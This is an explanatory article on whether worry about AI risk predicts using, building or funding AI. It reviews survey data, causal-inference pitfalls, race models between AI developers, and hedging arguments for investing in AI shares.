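# Does worry about AI risk predict using, building or funding AI?

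## The question and how a correlation can mislead

To worry about AI risk is to believe that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause serious harm, or to report concern about it. Many people who worry about AI still use it every day, some build it for a living, and people who said they feared AI founded some of the companies that now lead the field. The evidence on how worry relates to using, building or funding AI comes from surveys, experiments, career and investment records, and case histories. Most of this evidence consists of correlations, which are easy to misread.

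In June 2026, 52% of adults in the United States felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the yearly results since 2021 from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation:

| Feeling about AI | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
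| Concern outweighs excitement | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally strong | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Excitement outweighs concern | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time the chatbot ChatGPT reached the public. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition first. Pew still treats the 2021 answers as part of the same trend.

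The share of US adults who use AI chatbots kept growing, from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and 24% now use one daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Pew changed this question too, but the change is unlikely to explain the rise, because Pew used to ask whether people had ever used a chatbot, which also counted those who had tried one and given up. In a survey of 21 countries for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that more than half of respondents in 20 of them had used an AI application in the past year.

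These national totals don't show whether worry predicts behaviour. If 52% of adults worry and 49% use chatbots, anywhere from 1% to 49% of adults could do both. Finding the actual overlap requires data that record worry and behaviour for the same person.

### Kinds of worry and kinds of behaviour

Personal worry concerns harm to oneself, such as losing a job or privacy. Societal worry concerns harm to one's society, such as misinformation or damage to mental health or the environment. Catastrophic worry concerns humanity's survival or its control over its future.

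A person can worry about AI's effects on society without worrying about its effects on their own life. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 70% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* found the same imbalance within individuals. Of 403 US participants recruited online in October 2025, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

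People who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others too. Travis M. also asked about 16 concerns, from deepfakes and lost jobs to superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans in essentially every domain). Every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A study that measures only worry about jobs will therefore partly measure worry about other risks. But the factor leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so fear of unemployment and fear of extinction could still affect behavior differently.

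The behaviours differ at least as much. Using AI can mean anything from one attempt at a recipe to constant use at work. The polling company Gallup tested questions for a worldwide survey and found that even "daily" use was too broad a category, because people who used AI once a day felt quite differently about it from people who used it many times a day (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). Building AI includes capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems able to do more, and safety work, which aims to reduce harm from them. Funding includes buying shares in AI companies, investing in start-ups and giving grants or donations.

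Half the adult population uses chatbots, but so few people build AI or knowingly fund it that an ordinary opinion poll will include hardly any of them. A person can also stop using a chatbot in an afternoon, while changing careers takes years. So a finding about use is weak evidence about building or funding. Even for a single behaviour, stated attitudes are an uncertain guide. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

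### What a survey question counts as worry

Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement and offers a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked about concern alone in its March poll ("How concerned are you about AI"), with four possible answers, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. In a separate question, 35% of the same sample said they were very or somewhat excited. Since only 20% were outside the concerned group, at least 15% of adults must have been both concerned and excited. Quinnipiac counts these people as worried, but many of them would probably choose Pew's middle answer and so not be counted in its 52%.

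Pew's measure in effect subtracts excitement from concern, and excitement presumably leads people to use AI. If people who are "more concerned than excited" use AI less, that could be entirely because they are less excited.

Answers to questions about extinction differ even more. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of US adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that between late May and early June, 27% of registered voters had called human extinction from AI likely, and just 6% had put AI among their top two issues. These answers are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned about it, deny that it is likely, and still base their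 vote on housing prices. But a researcher would count 73% of adults as worried using the first question and only 6% of registered voters using the last.

People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten US adults think first of chatbots and about one in ten think first of robots and science fiction. Worry about robots like those in films may have little to do with whether a person asks ChatGPT for help with a letter.

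Gallup's interviews showed that a single scale fits people's feelings about AI poorly. Interviewers asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many would not choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant was not worried personally but feared for people early in their careers. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no items for each feeling. This design is better for a study of worry and behaviour because it allows a person to be both worried and enthusiastic.

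### Four ways a link can arise

Suppose a cross-sectional survey, which asks each person once, finds that worried people use AI less. Apart from chance, this result has four possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

Worry may change behaviour, as when a person who fears for their private data closes a chatbot account. Most readers will think of this explanation on their own, and it is the only one of the four in which changing people's worry would change what they do.

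Behaviour may change how much people worry. A programmer who watches an AI system finish a day's work in minutes may start to fear losing their job, while another who sees it fail at a simple task may stop worrying. Following the same people over time helps to separate this from the first explanation, because a cause must come before its effect, but it does not always work. *Assessing causal relationships using genetic proxies for exposures*, a methods paper on addictive behaviours, notes that people's drinking habits may change before anyone detects the early stages of heart disease. Similarly, a worker may have begun to worry, and cut back on AI, months before first being surveyed about either.

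A third factor, called a confounder, may affect both worry about AI risk and using, building or funding AI. Age, education, occupation and political outlook are all possible confounders. Researchers can try to remove their influence by comparing people who are alike in these factors, but they rarely know every confounder, and even modest errors in measuring one leave some of its influence in the result.

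Finally, the way a study selects people may produce the link. The simplest case is a study that includes only people who already show the behaviour, such as staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Interviews might show that most of these staff worry about catastrophe. Without the same figure for similar people who took other jobs, nobody can tell whether worry made people more likely to join, less likely to join or made no difference.

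Selection on both worry and behaviour can create a link where none exists. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom worry about AI, and suppose that 40% of the worried and 40% of the unworried use it. Everyone who worries about AI or uses it subscribes to a newsletter on the subject, and the 300 people who do neither do not. A survey of the subscribers will find that 40% of the worried use AI and 100% of the unworried do, since an unworried person had no other reason to subscribe. Worry seems to reduce use, though the two are unrelated among the full 1,000. Methodologists call this collider bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* describes how it arises when a risk factor and an outcome both affect who enters a study, and *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* stresses that it can remain after researchers have dealt carefully with confounding. Samples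 drawn from AI forums, conferences and mailing lists are open to this error.

### A worked example: how powerful people think AI is

An important confounder is the perceived power of AI, meaning how capable a person thinks AI is or will soon be. Someone who thinks AI is powerful has more reason both to fear it and to use it.

Take another invented population of 1,000 people. Half think AI is powerful, and 300 of these 500 worry about it. The other half think it weak, and only 50 of them worry. Weekly use runs as follows:

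| Group | People | Weekly users | Share who use AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think AI powerful, worried | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Think AI powerful, not worried | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Think AI weak, worried | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Think AI weak, not worried | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| All worried | 350 | 185 | 53% |
| All not worried | 650 | 230 | 35% |

People who worry about AI risk use AI less than people who don't, by 10 percentage points, both among those who think AI is powerful and among those who think it is weak. But when the two groups are combined, the worried use AI more, by about 17 points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

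The reversal comes from the make-up of the two groups. Of the 350 worried people, 300 (86%) think AI powerful, which gives them a strong reason to use it; of the 650 unworried, only 200 (31%) do. Among worried and unworried people alike, the usage rate is 50 points higher for those who think AI powerful. The 55-point difference in make-up therefore adds 50 × 0.55, or about 27.5 points, to the gap in use between the worried and the unworried. Worry itself goes with 10 points less use, which leaves the worried about 17.5 points ahead. With these usage rates, the worried use AI more overall whenever the difference in make-up exceeds 20 points.

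One can remove the distortion by calculating how many of the worried and the unworried would use AI if both groups held the same views of its power. If half of each group thought AI powerful, the worried would again be 10 points less likely to use it, at 35% (the average of 60% and 10%) compared with 45% for the unworried (the average of 70% and 20%).

Both results are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. If a company knows only that a stranger worries about AI, its best estimate of the chance that the stranger uses AI is 53%. A campaigner who wants to predict what will happen if people worry more, while their view of AI's power stays the same, should use the 10-point deficit. Even that deficit is an effect of worry only if there are no other confounders.

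Comparing people who think AI is equally powerful can also mislead if worry and use shape that view. Frequent users may come to think AI is powerful because they use it, and worried people may do so because of what they read about the dangers. Sorting people by perceived power would then select them on a consequence of both worry and use, which is the newsletter problem again. A convincing study therefore needs to measure perceived power before the worry and use it is supposed to explain.

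### Countries and persons

International surveys can mislead in a related way, because a correlation between countries may not hold between the people in them. Even if countries where more people worry about AI also had more users, worried people might use AI less than others do. In 1950 the sociologist Robinson demonstrated this problem in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, using US census data from 1930. About 10% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive among individuals, at 0.118. Across the 48 states the correlation was −0.526, meaning that states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. A likely reason is that immigrants had settled in states where schooling was better.

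Robinson gives an arithmetical explanation of why this can happen. You can work out from a state's percentages how many people have each characteristic, but not how many have both. In a country where half the people worry about AI and half use it, the worried half could include all of the users or none of them.

Comparing countries can give the wrong impression of how individuals differ. In Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, which covers 25 countries, people who use the internet less often are especially likely to be more concerned than excited. Yet concern is among the highest in the United States, Italy and Australia, where most people are online, so the country results alone could suggest that internet use raises concern.

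### What would settle the three questions

The best evidence on whether worry affects AI use would come from an experiment that raises worry in a randomly chosen half of a sample, then compares records of both halves' AI use over the following weeks. Random assignment deals with confounders and ensures that the change in worry comes before the use being measured. But it is difficult to change only worry, because articles about AI's dangers often also present it as powerful. Surveys of the public can show how worry and use are correlated, and repeated surveys of the same people can show which changed first.

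Nobody can randomly assign people the convictions that shape a career. For building AI, the closest substitute for an experiment would be a study that records worry early, for example among all computer science students in several year groups, and then follows everyone into their careers, including those who never work on AI. It would have to compare people of similar skill who thought AI equally powerful, and count capabilities work and safety work separately.

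To test whether worry predicts funding, researchers would need records of what people own and give away, matched to worries they had stated beforehand. They would also need to know why people invested. An investor may buy shares in an AI company because they expect it to do well, or as a hedge, which is an asset that pays most in the situation they fear. Many people own such shares only because their pension fund tracks the whole market. It would therefore be more informative to measure how far worried investors' holdings differ, in either direction, from those of similar but unworried investors.

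## Theory: why worry could keep people away from AI or draw them in

Worry about AI risk could plausibly push a person towards AI or away from it. Several theories explain how, and they can be tested because they differ about which worries matter and for whom.

### Deterrence

The most obvious theory is that people avoid what they expect to hurt them. Consumer researchers often build this idea into the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. In Davis's model, people intend to use a technology if they think it is useful and easy to use. Later researchers added perceived risk, which can lower that intention directly, as when someone finds a chatbot handy but won't tell it about an illness. Perceived risk can also lower the intention indirectly by making the technology seem less useful and harder to use, as when a lawyer who fears that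 a chatbot will invent citations has to check every one.

*Between Innovation and Caution* (2025) applies the extended model to generative AI products, using an online survey of 344 US adults. Perceived risk lowered willingness to buy indirectly, through people's attitude to the products and how useful and easy to use they thought the products were. The size of the effect depended on how readily people adopt new things. But the survey measured willingness to buy, not use, and someone who dislikes AI may call it both risky and useless.

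In a 1994 study of technologies other than AI, the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that people who judged a technology to be risky tended to judge its benefits to be low, although a technology can be both risky and beneficial. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits, and this often changed their judgements of both. Reading that nuclear power had large benefits, for example, could lower a person's estimate of its dangers. Finucane and her colleagues proposed that people base both judgements on an overall feeling of liking or dislike.

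If people judge AI in the same way, disliking AI could make them both worry about it and refuse to use it. A warning about AI might then put people off by making it seem both more dangerous and less useful. This pattern is only a tendency, since some people in the Quinnipiac poll were both concerned and excited about AI.

Deterrence also makes sense only where staying away from AI avoids the harm. A person who fears for their private data can protect it by not typing it into a chatbot. A translator who fears for their job gains nothing by refusing to use AI, since clients can use it anyway, and may be safer learning to work with it. Personal worry could therefore reduce use in the first case and increase it in the second. If people who fear for their data use AI as much as others who think it equally powerful, this worry deters them very little or not at all. If people who fear for their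 jobs are no quicker than their colleagues to learn AI, the idea that they use it to protect themselves is doubtful.

### The weak incentive to abstain

One person who refuses to use AI does almost nothing to reduce a societal or catastrophic risk, but bears the whole loss of going without it. Suppose that 500 million people use chatbots equally, and that their combined use adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If the added risk is proportional to use, one person who quits lowers the chance by 1 in 50 billion. For someone who values their own survival at $10 million, that reduction is worth a fiftieth of a cent, which is less than the value of a few seconds saved by using the chatbot.

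This reasoning applies only to people who consider their own interests. Among them, it predicts roughly no link between worry about catastrophe and AI use. Someone who valued all 8 billion lives as highly as their own would put the benefit of quitting at $1.6 million. They would need a different argument to keep using AI, for instance that it helps them do work that reduces the risk by more than quitting would, or that investors would make up for any lost subscriptions.

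People also do many things that this kind of arithmetic cannot justify. They vote in national elections and join boycotts because they think it is right or want to set an example. If people who fear extinction gave up chatbots as often as people who fear for their privacy, their weak incentive to do so would evidently not determine their choice.

### Race reasoning

The belief that AI will arrive whatever they do can also give people a reason to build it. Race reasoning holds that careful people should build dangerous AI first, since someone will build it anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the frontier laboratory Anthropic, makes part of this argument. It says that not building AI may put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

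*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

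A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, ranging from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

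- Its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse/µ*.
- If it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster of *ε*. The chance that it would have won is 1/*n*, so it loses *ε/n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Setting *se/µ* equal to 1/*n* gives

*s = µ / (en)*,

or full safety if that number is above 1. More rivals lower safety because recklessness costs a team something only when it wins, and in a crowded race it seldom wins. The advantage it gets from cutting a corner stays the same.

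Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the bigger risks, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of *Δ*, it can afford a safety level of only *Δ/e*. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

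| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. With more information, some teams learn that they are weak or that a rival is close behind, and they cut safety sharply. Adding teams raises the chance of disaster throughout the table, but it can lower that chance when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats several others. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

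The result about information depends on how the race works. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) later modeled states competing over a dangerous military technology. News about a rival can also reduce competition in this model, because states compete less when they learn that one is far ahead. Public information is less risky than private information in the model, unless a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. Armstrong and colleagues assume an extreme version of such a race, where whoever has the slightest lead wins outright.

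### Does a careful newcomer help?

Someone who joins a race to make it safer also adds a rival. In a model with two teams, full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team that behaves like the other two raises it to 67%.

Race reasoning depends on the newcomer being more careful than that. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider such a team, but its effect can be worked out from their assumptions. Suppose the newcomer takes every precaution whatever its rivals do, and has the same range of capability. Its precautions slow it down so much that it wins only about 4% of the time. The other two teams, facing more competition, lower their safety from 0.50 to 0.48. The two effects almost exactly cancel, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. To do much good, the newcomer would have to be far more capable than its rivals or get them to take more care.

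Models differ on whether a careful competitor can get rivals to take more care. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. More firms again mean more speed and less safety. But a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, according to an account by the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026), and a cautious public project could have a similar effect. A company whose investors expect it to lead would find it hard to make that commitment believable.

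Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one laboratory holds back, its rivals slow down only partly. In Gan's main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The 75% is an illustrative input, not an estimate, so the comparison matters more than the individual figures. It suggests that a worried person who could help establish a common rule might do far more good than one who joined or left a single laboratory.

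### Why fear may not stop a racer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, they all race, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan similarly finds that a catastrophe that both the United States and China would suffer does not affect either country's decision.

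The risk cancels out fully only if taking part leaves it unchanged. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% either way, fear of it counts equally against competing and staying out. If one more competitor raises the chance to 22%, that competitor has to weigh the extra two percentage points against the prize. A worried person can therefore use race reasoning only if they believe their own work adds little to the danger or reduces it.

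Fear can also restrain competitors who watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms developing AI while a safety threshold slowly rises. If their capabilities pass the threshold, both firms risk disaster. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, and when it is high enough, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that pauses can count on its rival to hold back because the rival also wants to avoid disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that starts racing can build a bigger lead before the other reacts.

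Competing firms may also delay entering a market so that they can learn from others' experiments, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition*.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave once they are in a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, and the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as the 60% group.

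The researchers tested for effects of the rival's behaviour only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the result needs replication. Also, only the person who took the risks could suffer the setback, and nobody could decline to race. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about who joins a race, but it casts doubt on the assumption that people who join because they are careful will stay careful when they fall behind.

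Another argument for building AI is that a company can influence how its competitors behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company develops safety methods that others copy and attracts staff through responsible practices, which pushes competitors to adopt those practices too. Amodei says this is not a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But it works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The argument succeeds only if the good influence outweighs that acceleration.

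Under both arguments, worry about catastrophe should make people more likely to build AI if they think powerful AI is coming regardless. Both would be weaker if, among equally worried people with similar skills, those who think AI is inevitable were no more likely to join a frontier laboratory than those who think governments could stop it. They would also be weaker if people began to reason in terms of an AI race only after accepting a job there.

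### Hedging

Fear of AI can give an investor a reason to buy shares in AI companies, because those shares may pay more when AI has reduced the investor's income. Suppose an investor earns 100 in normal times but only 40 if AI displaces them. A share in an AI company pays 10 normally and 60 if displacement happens. At a 10% chance of displacement, the share's expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15.

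The share is worth more than 15 to this investor, because it pays most when they are poor and need the money most. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, the value of a little extra money is 1 divided by income. It is therefore 2.5 times as high at an income of 40 as at 100. To find what a small holding is worth, weight each payoff by its probability and by the value of money in that situation, then divide by the average value of money:

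(0.9 × 10/100 + 0.1 × 60/40) ÷ (0.9/100 + 0.1/40) = 0.24 ÷ 0.0115 ≈ 20.9

At a 20% chance of displacement, by the same calculation, the share is worth 0.38 ÷ 0.013, or about 29.2. Someone whose income AI could not affect would value it at only its expected payoff, which is 15 in the first case and 20 in the second. The hedge is therefore worth about 5.9 and 9.2 respectively.

The share's value rises by about 8.4 when the chance of displacement rises from 10% to 20%, and 5 of that comes from the higher expected payoff. So worried people might own more AI shares only because they think AI is powerful, not to hedge.

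*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) builds the hedging idea into a model of the whole stock market. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote almost everything after the preface, working from Chen's outline and tests. In the main example, an AI breakthrough raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, which leaves the household a quarter poorer. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by a fifth. If such a breakthrough has a 1% chance each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs.

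In Chen's model, the premium on AI shares lasts because households can't hedge fully, since they can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. The example shows how strong the motive to hedge could be if investors thought this way. High prices for AI shares are not evidence that they do, because hopes of large profits would also raise prices.

The paper also includes a proposition that a household unable to hedge may want to block AI development altogether. Chen warns in the preface that the proposition is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. If the idea is sound, owning AI shares could make people less opposed to AI, and a link between attitudes and investment would then reflect the effect of investing on attitudes.

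AI shares can't hedge against extinction because nobody would be left to spend the payoff. Suppose that half of the 10% chance of displacement in the two-state example is instead a chance of extinction. Payoffs after extinction count for nothing, so the value of the share falls from 20.9 to about 16.1. If the whole 10% is a chance of extinction, the share is worth 10, the same as it is to someone with no fear of AI. Chen also finds that extinction risk lowers the price of AI shares, from 26.5 times their dividends to 20.5 times when one breakthrough in five ends in extinction. An investor who fears extinction could still profit if AI shares soared during a period of warning, but they would have to sell in time and have some use for the money.

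If people buy AI shares as a hedge, fear of losing one's income to AI should predict owning them, while fear of extinction should not. The best test would compare people who make the same forecasts about AI but differ in how much they stand to lose. If translators who expect rapid progress hold no more AI shares than plumbers of similar wealth who expect the same, hedging explains little. The comparison has to hold wealth constant because many translators may have no savings to invest.

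### Mission hedging

Someone who fears extinction may still want money to spend on preventing it if warning signs appear. Mission hedging applies this idea to donations. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued in a 2017 paper that a charitable foundation may do better by investing in companies whose activities it opposes, because the investment pays most when those activities grow and the foundation has the most work to do.

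Suppose a foundation that works on AI safety has $100 to invest, and that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Each dollar does one unit of good if progress is slow and three if it is fast. If the foundation holds cash, it has $100 in both cases, and the expected good is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 × 3 = 200 units. If it buys AI shares instead, they will be worth $60 if progress is slow and $130 if it is fast. The shares are worth only $95 on average, but their expected good is higher, at 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 130 × 3 = 225 units.

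The argument depends on whether money does more good when progress is fast. If the crucial decisions come early, or if many other donors start giving once the danger is obvious, a late grant may achieve little. If each unit of money did only half as much good under fast progress as under slow, cash would produce 75 units of good and the shares 62.5.

Critics also point to a conflict of interest. A foundation that grows richer as an AI company succeeds may hesitate to pay for research or campaigns that would hurt the company, and outsiders may distrust its judgement even if it doesn't hesitate. Index funds or outside managers could reduce the problem, though the foundation would still gain from the industry's growth.

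Another objection is that investment makes it cheaper for developers to raise money. Money put into a start-up goes straight to the company. Money spent on existing shares on the stock market goes to the seller, but the extra demand can push up the share price, making it easier for the company to raise funds or pay staff in shares. Defenders reply that a small foundation barely moves a huge company's share price. But even a tiny increase in risk can matter a great deal to someone who cares about everyone it affects, which is also the weakness in the user's excuse for keeping a chatbot.

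If donors practise mission hedging, we would expect those who worry about societal or catastrophic risks from AI to hold more AI shares in the funds they plan to give away than in their private savings, and to give more when those shares rise. Identifying who does this requires investment records.

### Predictions and tests

Each test below compares people who think AI equally powerful.

| Mechanism | Behaviour | Predicted link with worry | Evidence against it |
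| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | Using AI | Negative, for harms that a person can avoid by not using it | People who fear for their data use AI as much as others |
| Protecting one's job | Using AI | Positive, for fear of losing work to AI | Workers who fear for their jobs are no quicker to learn AI |
| Weak incentive to abstain | Using AI | About zero, for societal and catastrophic worry | People who fear extinction give up AI as often as those who fear for their data |
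| Race reasoning | Building AI | Positive, for catastrophic worry among people who think AI inevitable | Equally worried people who think governments could stop AI are just as likely to build it |
| Hedging | Buying AI shares | Positive for fear of lost income, none for fear of extinction | People with more income at risk hold no more AI shares than others of similar wealth |
| Mission hedging | Investing donation money in AI | Positive, for societal and catastrophic worry | Worried donors hold no more AI shares in their giving funds than in their savings |

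## Surveys of the public: do worried people use AI less?

In most surveys that measure both worry and AI use, worried people use AI slightly less than others do, though for some kinds of worry the difference disappears or reverses. People who doubt that AI gives correct answers use it much less than people who are worried about AI in general.

### Daily, occasional and non-users

Between April and July 2026, Gallup and Microsoft surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, as Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, presents the results for Gallup: optimism outweighs concern overall, but worry is high in Western countries. Antipov (2026), in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*, gives the share of people who worry by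 how often they use AI in two of these countries:

| Group | United States | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily users | 68% | 54% |
| Less frequent users | 80% | 72% |
| Never used AI | 74% | 69% |
| Everyone who has heard of AI | 74% | 64% |

Daily users worry least in both the United States and Canada, but occasional users worry more than people who have never tried AI. If worry mainly kept people from trying AI, non-users should worry most. In the United States, non-users worry exactly as much as the average for everyone who has heard of AI, about 74%, so people who have used it must also average about 74%. Worry there differs between daily and occasional users, but not between users as a whole and non-users. In Canada, non-users worry more than the overall average of 64%, so people who have used AI must average less than 64%.

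These percentages show how many users worry. Finding how many worried people use AI also requires the size of each group. Suppose that of every 1,000 US adults who have heard of AI, 300 use it daily, 300 use it less often and 400 have never used it, a split that fits Gallup's overall figure of 74%. Then 740 people worry, and 204 of them (28%) use AI daily. Of the 260 who don't worry, 96 (37%) use it daily. In this example, daily use is 9 percentage points lower among the worried, but 40% of both the worried and the unworried have never used AI.

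Worry may keep people who have tried AI from using it regularly, or regular use may reduce their worry. Diego-Rosell told Gault that causality was "the biggest unanswered question" in the data (*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

AI use is much more closely tied to trust in AI's accuracy than to worry about AI. Antipov reports that in the United States, 45% of daily users strongly trust AI to give accurate information, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of people who use it less often and 8% of those who have never used it. Between daily users and non-users, trust differs by 37 points and worry by only 6. Trust could be a result of use as well as a reason for it, but people who think a chatbot makes things up have a reason not to use it, while those who think AI will harm society may still find it handy for rewriting a letter.

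Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an even weaker link between worry and daily use in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults. Half of all respondents said AI worried them, and so did 48% of daily users. Since 27% of respondents used AI daily, about 51% of the others must have been worried. In a random sample of this size, chance alone would be likely to produce a gap of no more than about 3 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the researchers recruited people online with quotas, not at random. Online panels may also include too few people who avoid new technology, which would hide some of any deterrent effect.

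Many US adults who use AI also worry about it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey by Elon University. It found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the previous week, and that 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people. At least 34% of adults must therefore be in both groups, so at least 52% of weekly users shared the worry.

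Some worries can arise only from using AI. In the same survey, 51% of users said they at least sometimes felt lazy or felt they were taking shortcuts, and 39% said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers. Counting these feelings as worry about AI would make users look more worried than non-users, even though the feelings played no part in their decision to start using it.

### Worried countries and worried people

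A comparison of countries seems to contradict the finding that frequent users worry less. Among the 37 countries, worry was most common in the United States, followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada, the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). Antipov reports that an average of 29% of people in these seven countries use AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

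But a pattern between countries may not hold within them, as Robinson's census figures showed. Daily users in the United States worry less than other Americans, but 68% of them still worry, about the same share as among Canadians who have never used AI. Something must be raising worry among both users and non-users in the United States. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people who are already anxious about other things may extend that anxiety to AI. This might also explain why Egypt and Palestine were the only places besides the United States where negative feelings about AI outnumbered positive ones.

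High use does not go with high worry everywhere. In Singapore, 79% of adults have tried AI and 46% use it daily, yet Begeek describes people there as much more optimistic than Americans. Gault reports that positive feelings were more common in the surveyed countries where more people had adopted AI. The paradox therefore holds in a few rich countries and is no reason to expect worry to rise wherever use does.

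The national figures also cover very different shares of each population, because Gallup asked people how they felt about AI only if they had heard of it. In Malawi, just 12% had. Those people are probably better educated and more often online than other Malawians, so we can learn little from their answers about how Malawians in general would feel if they knew about AI.

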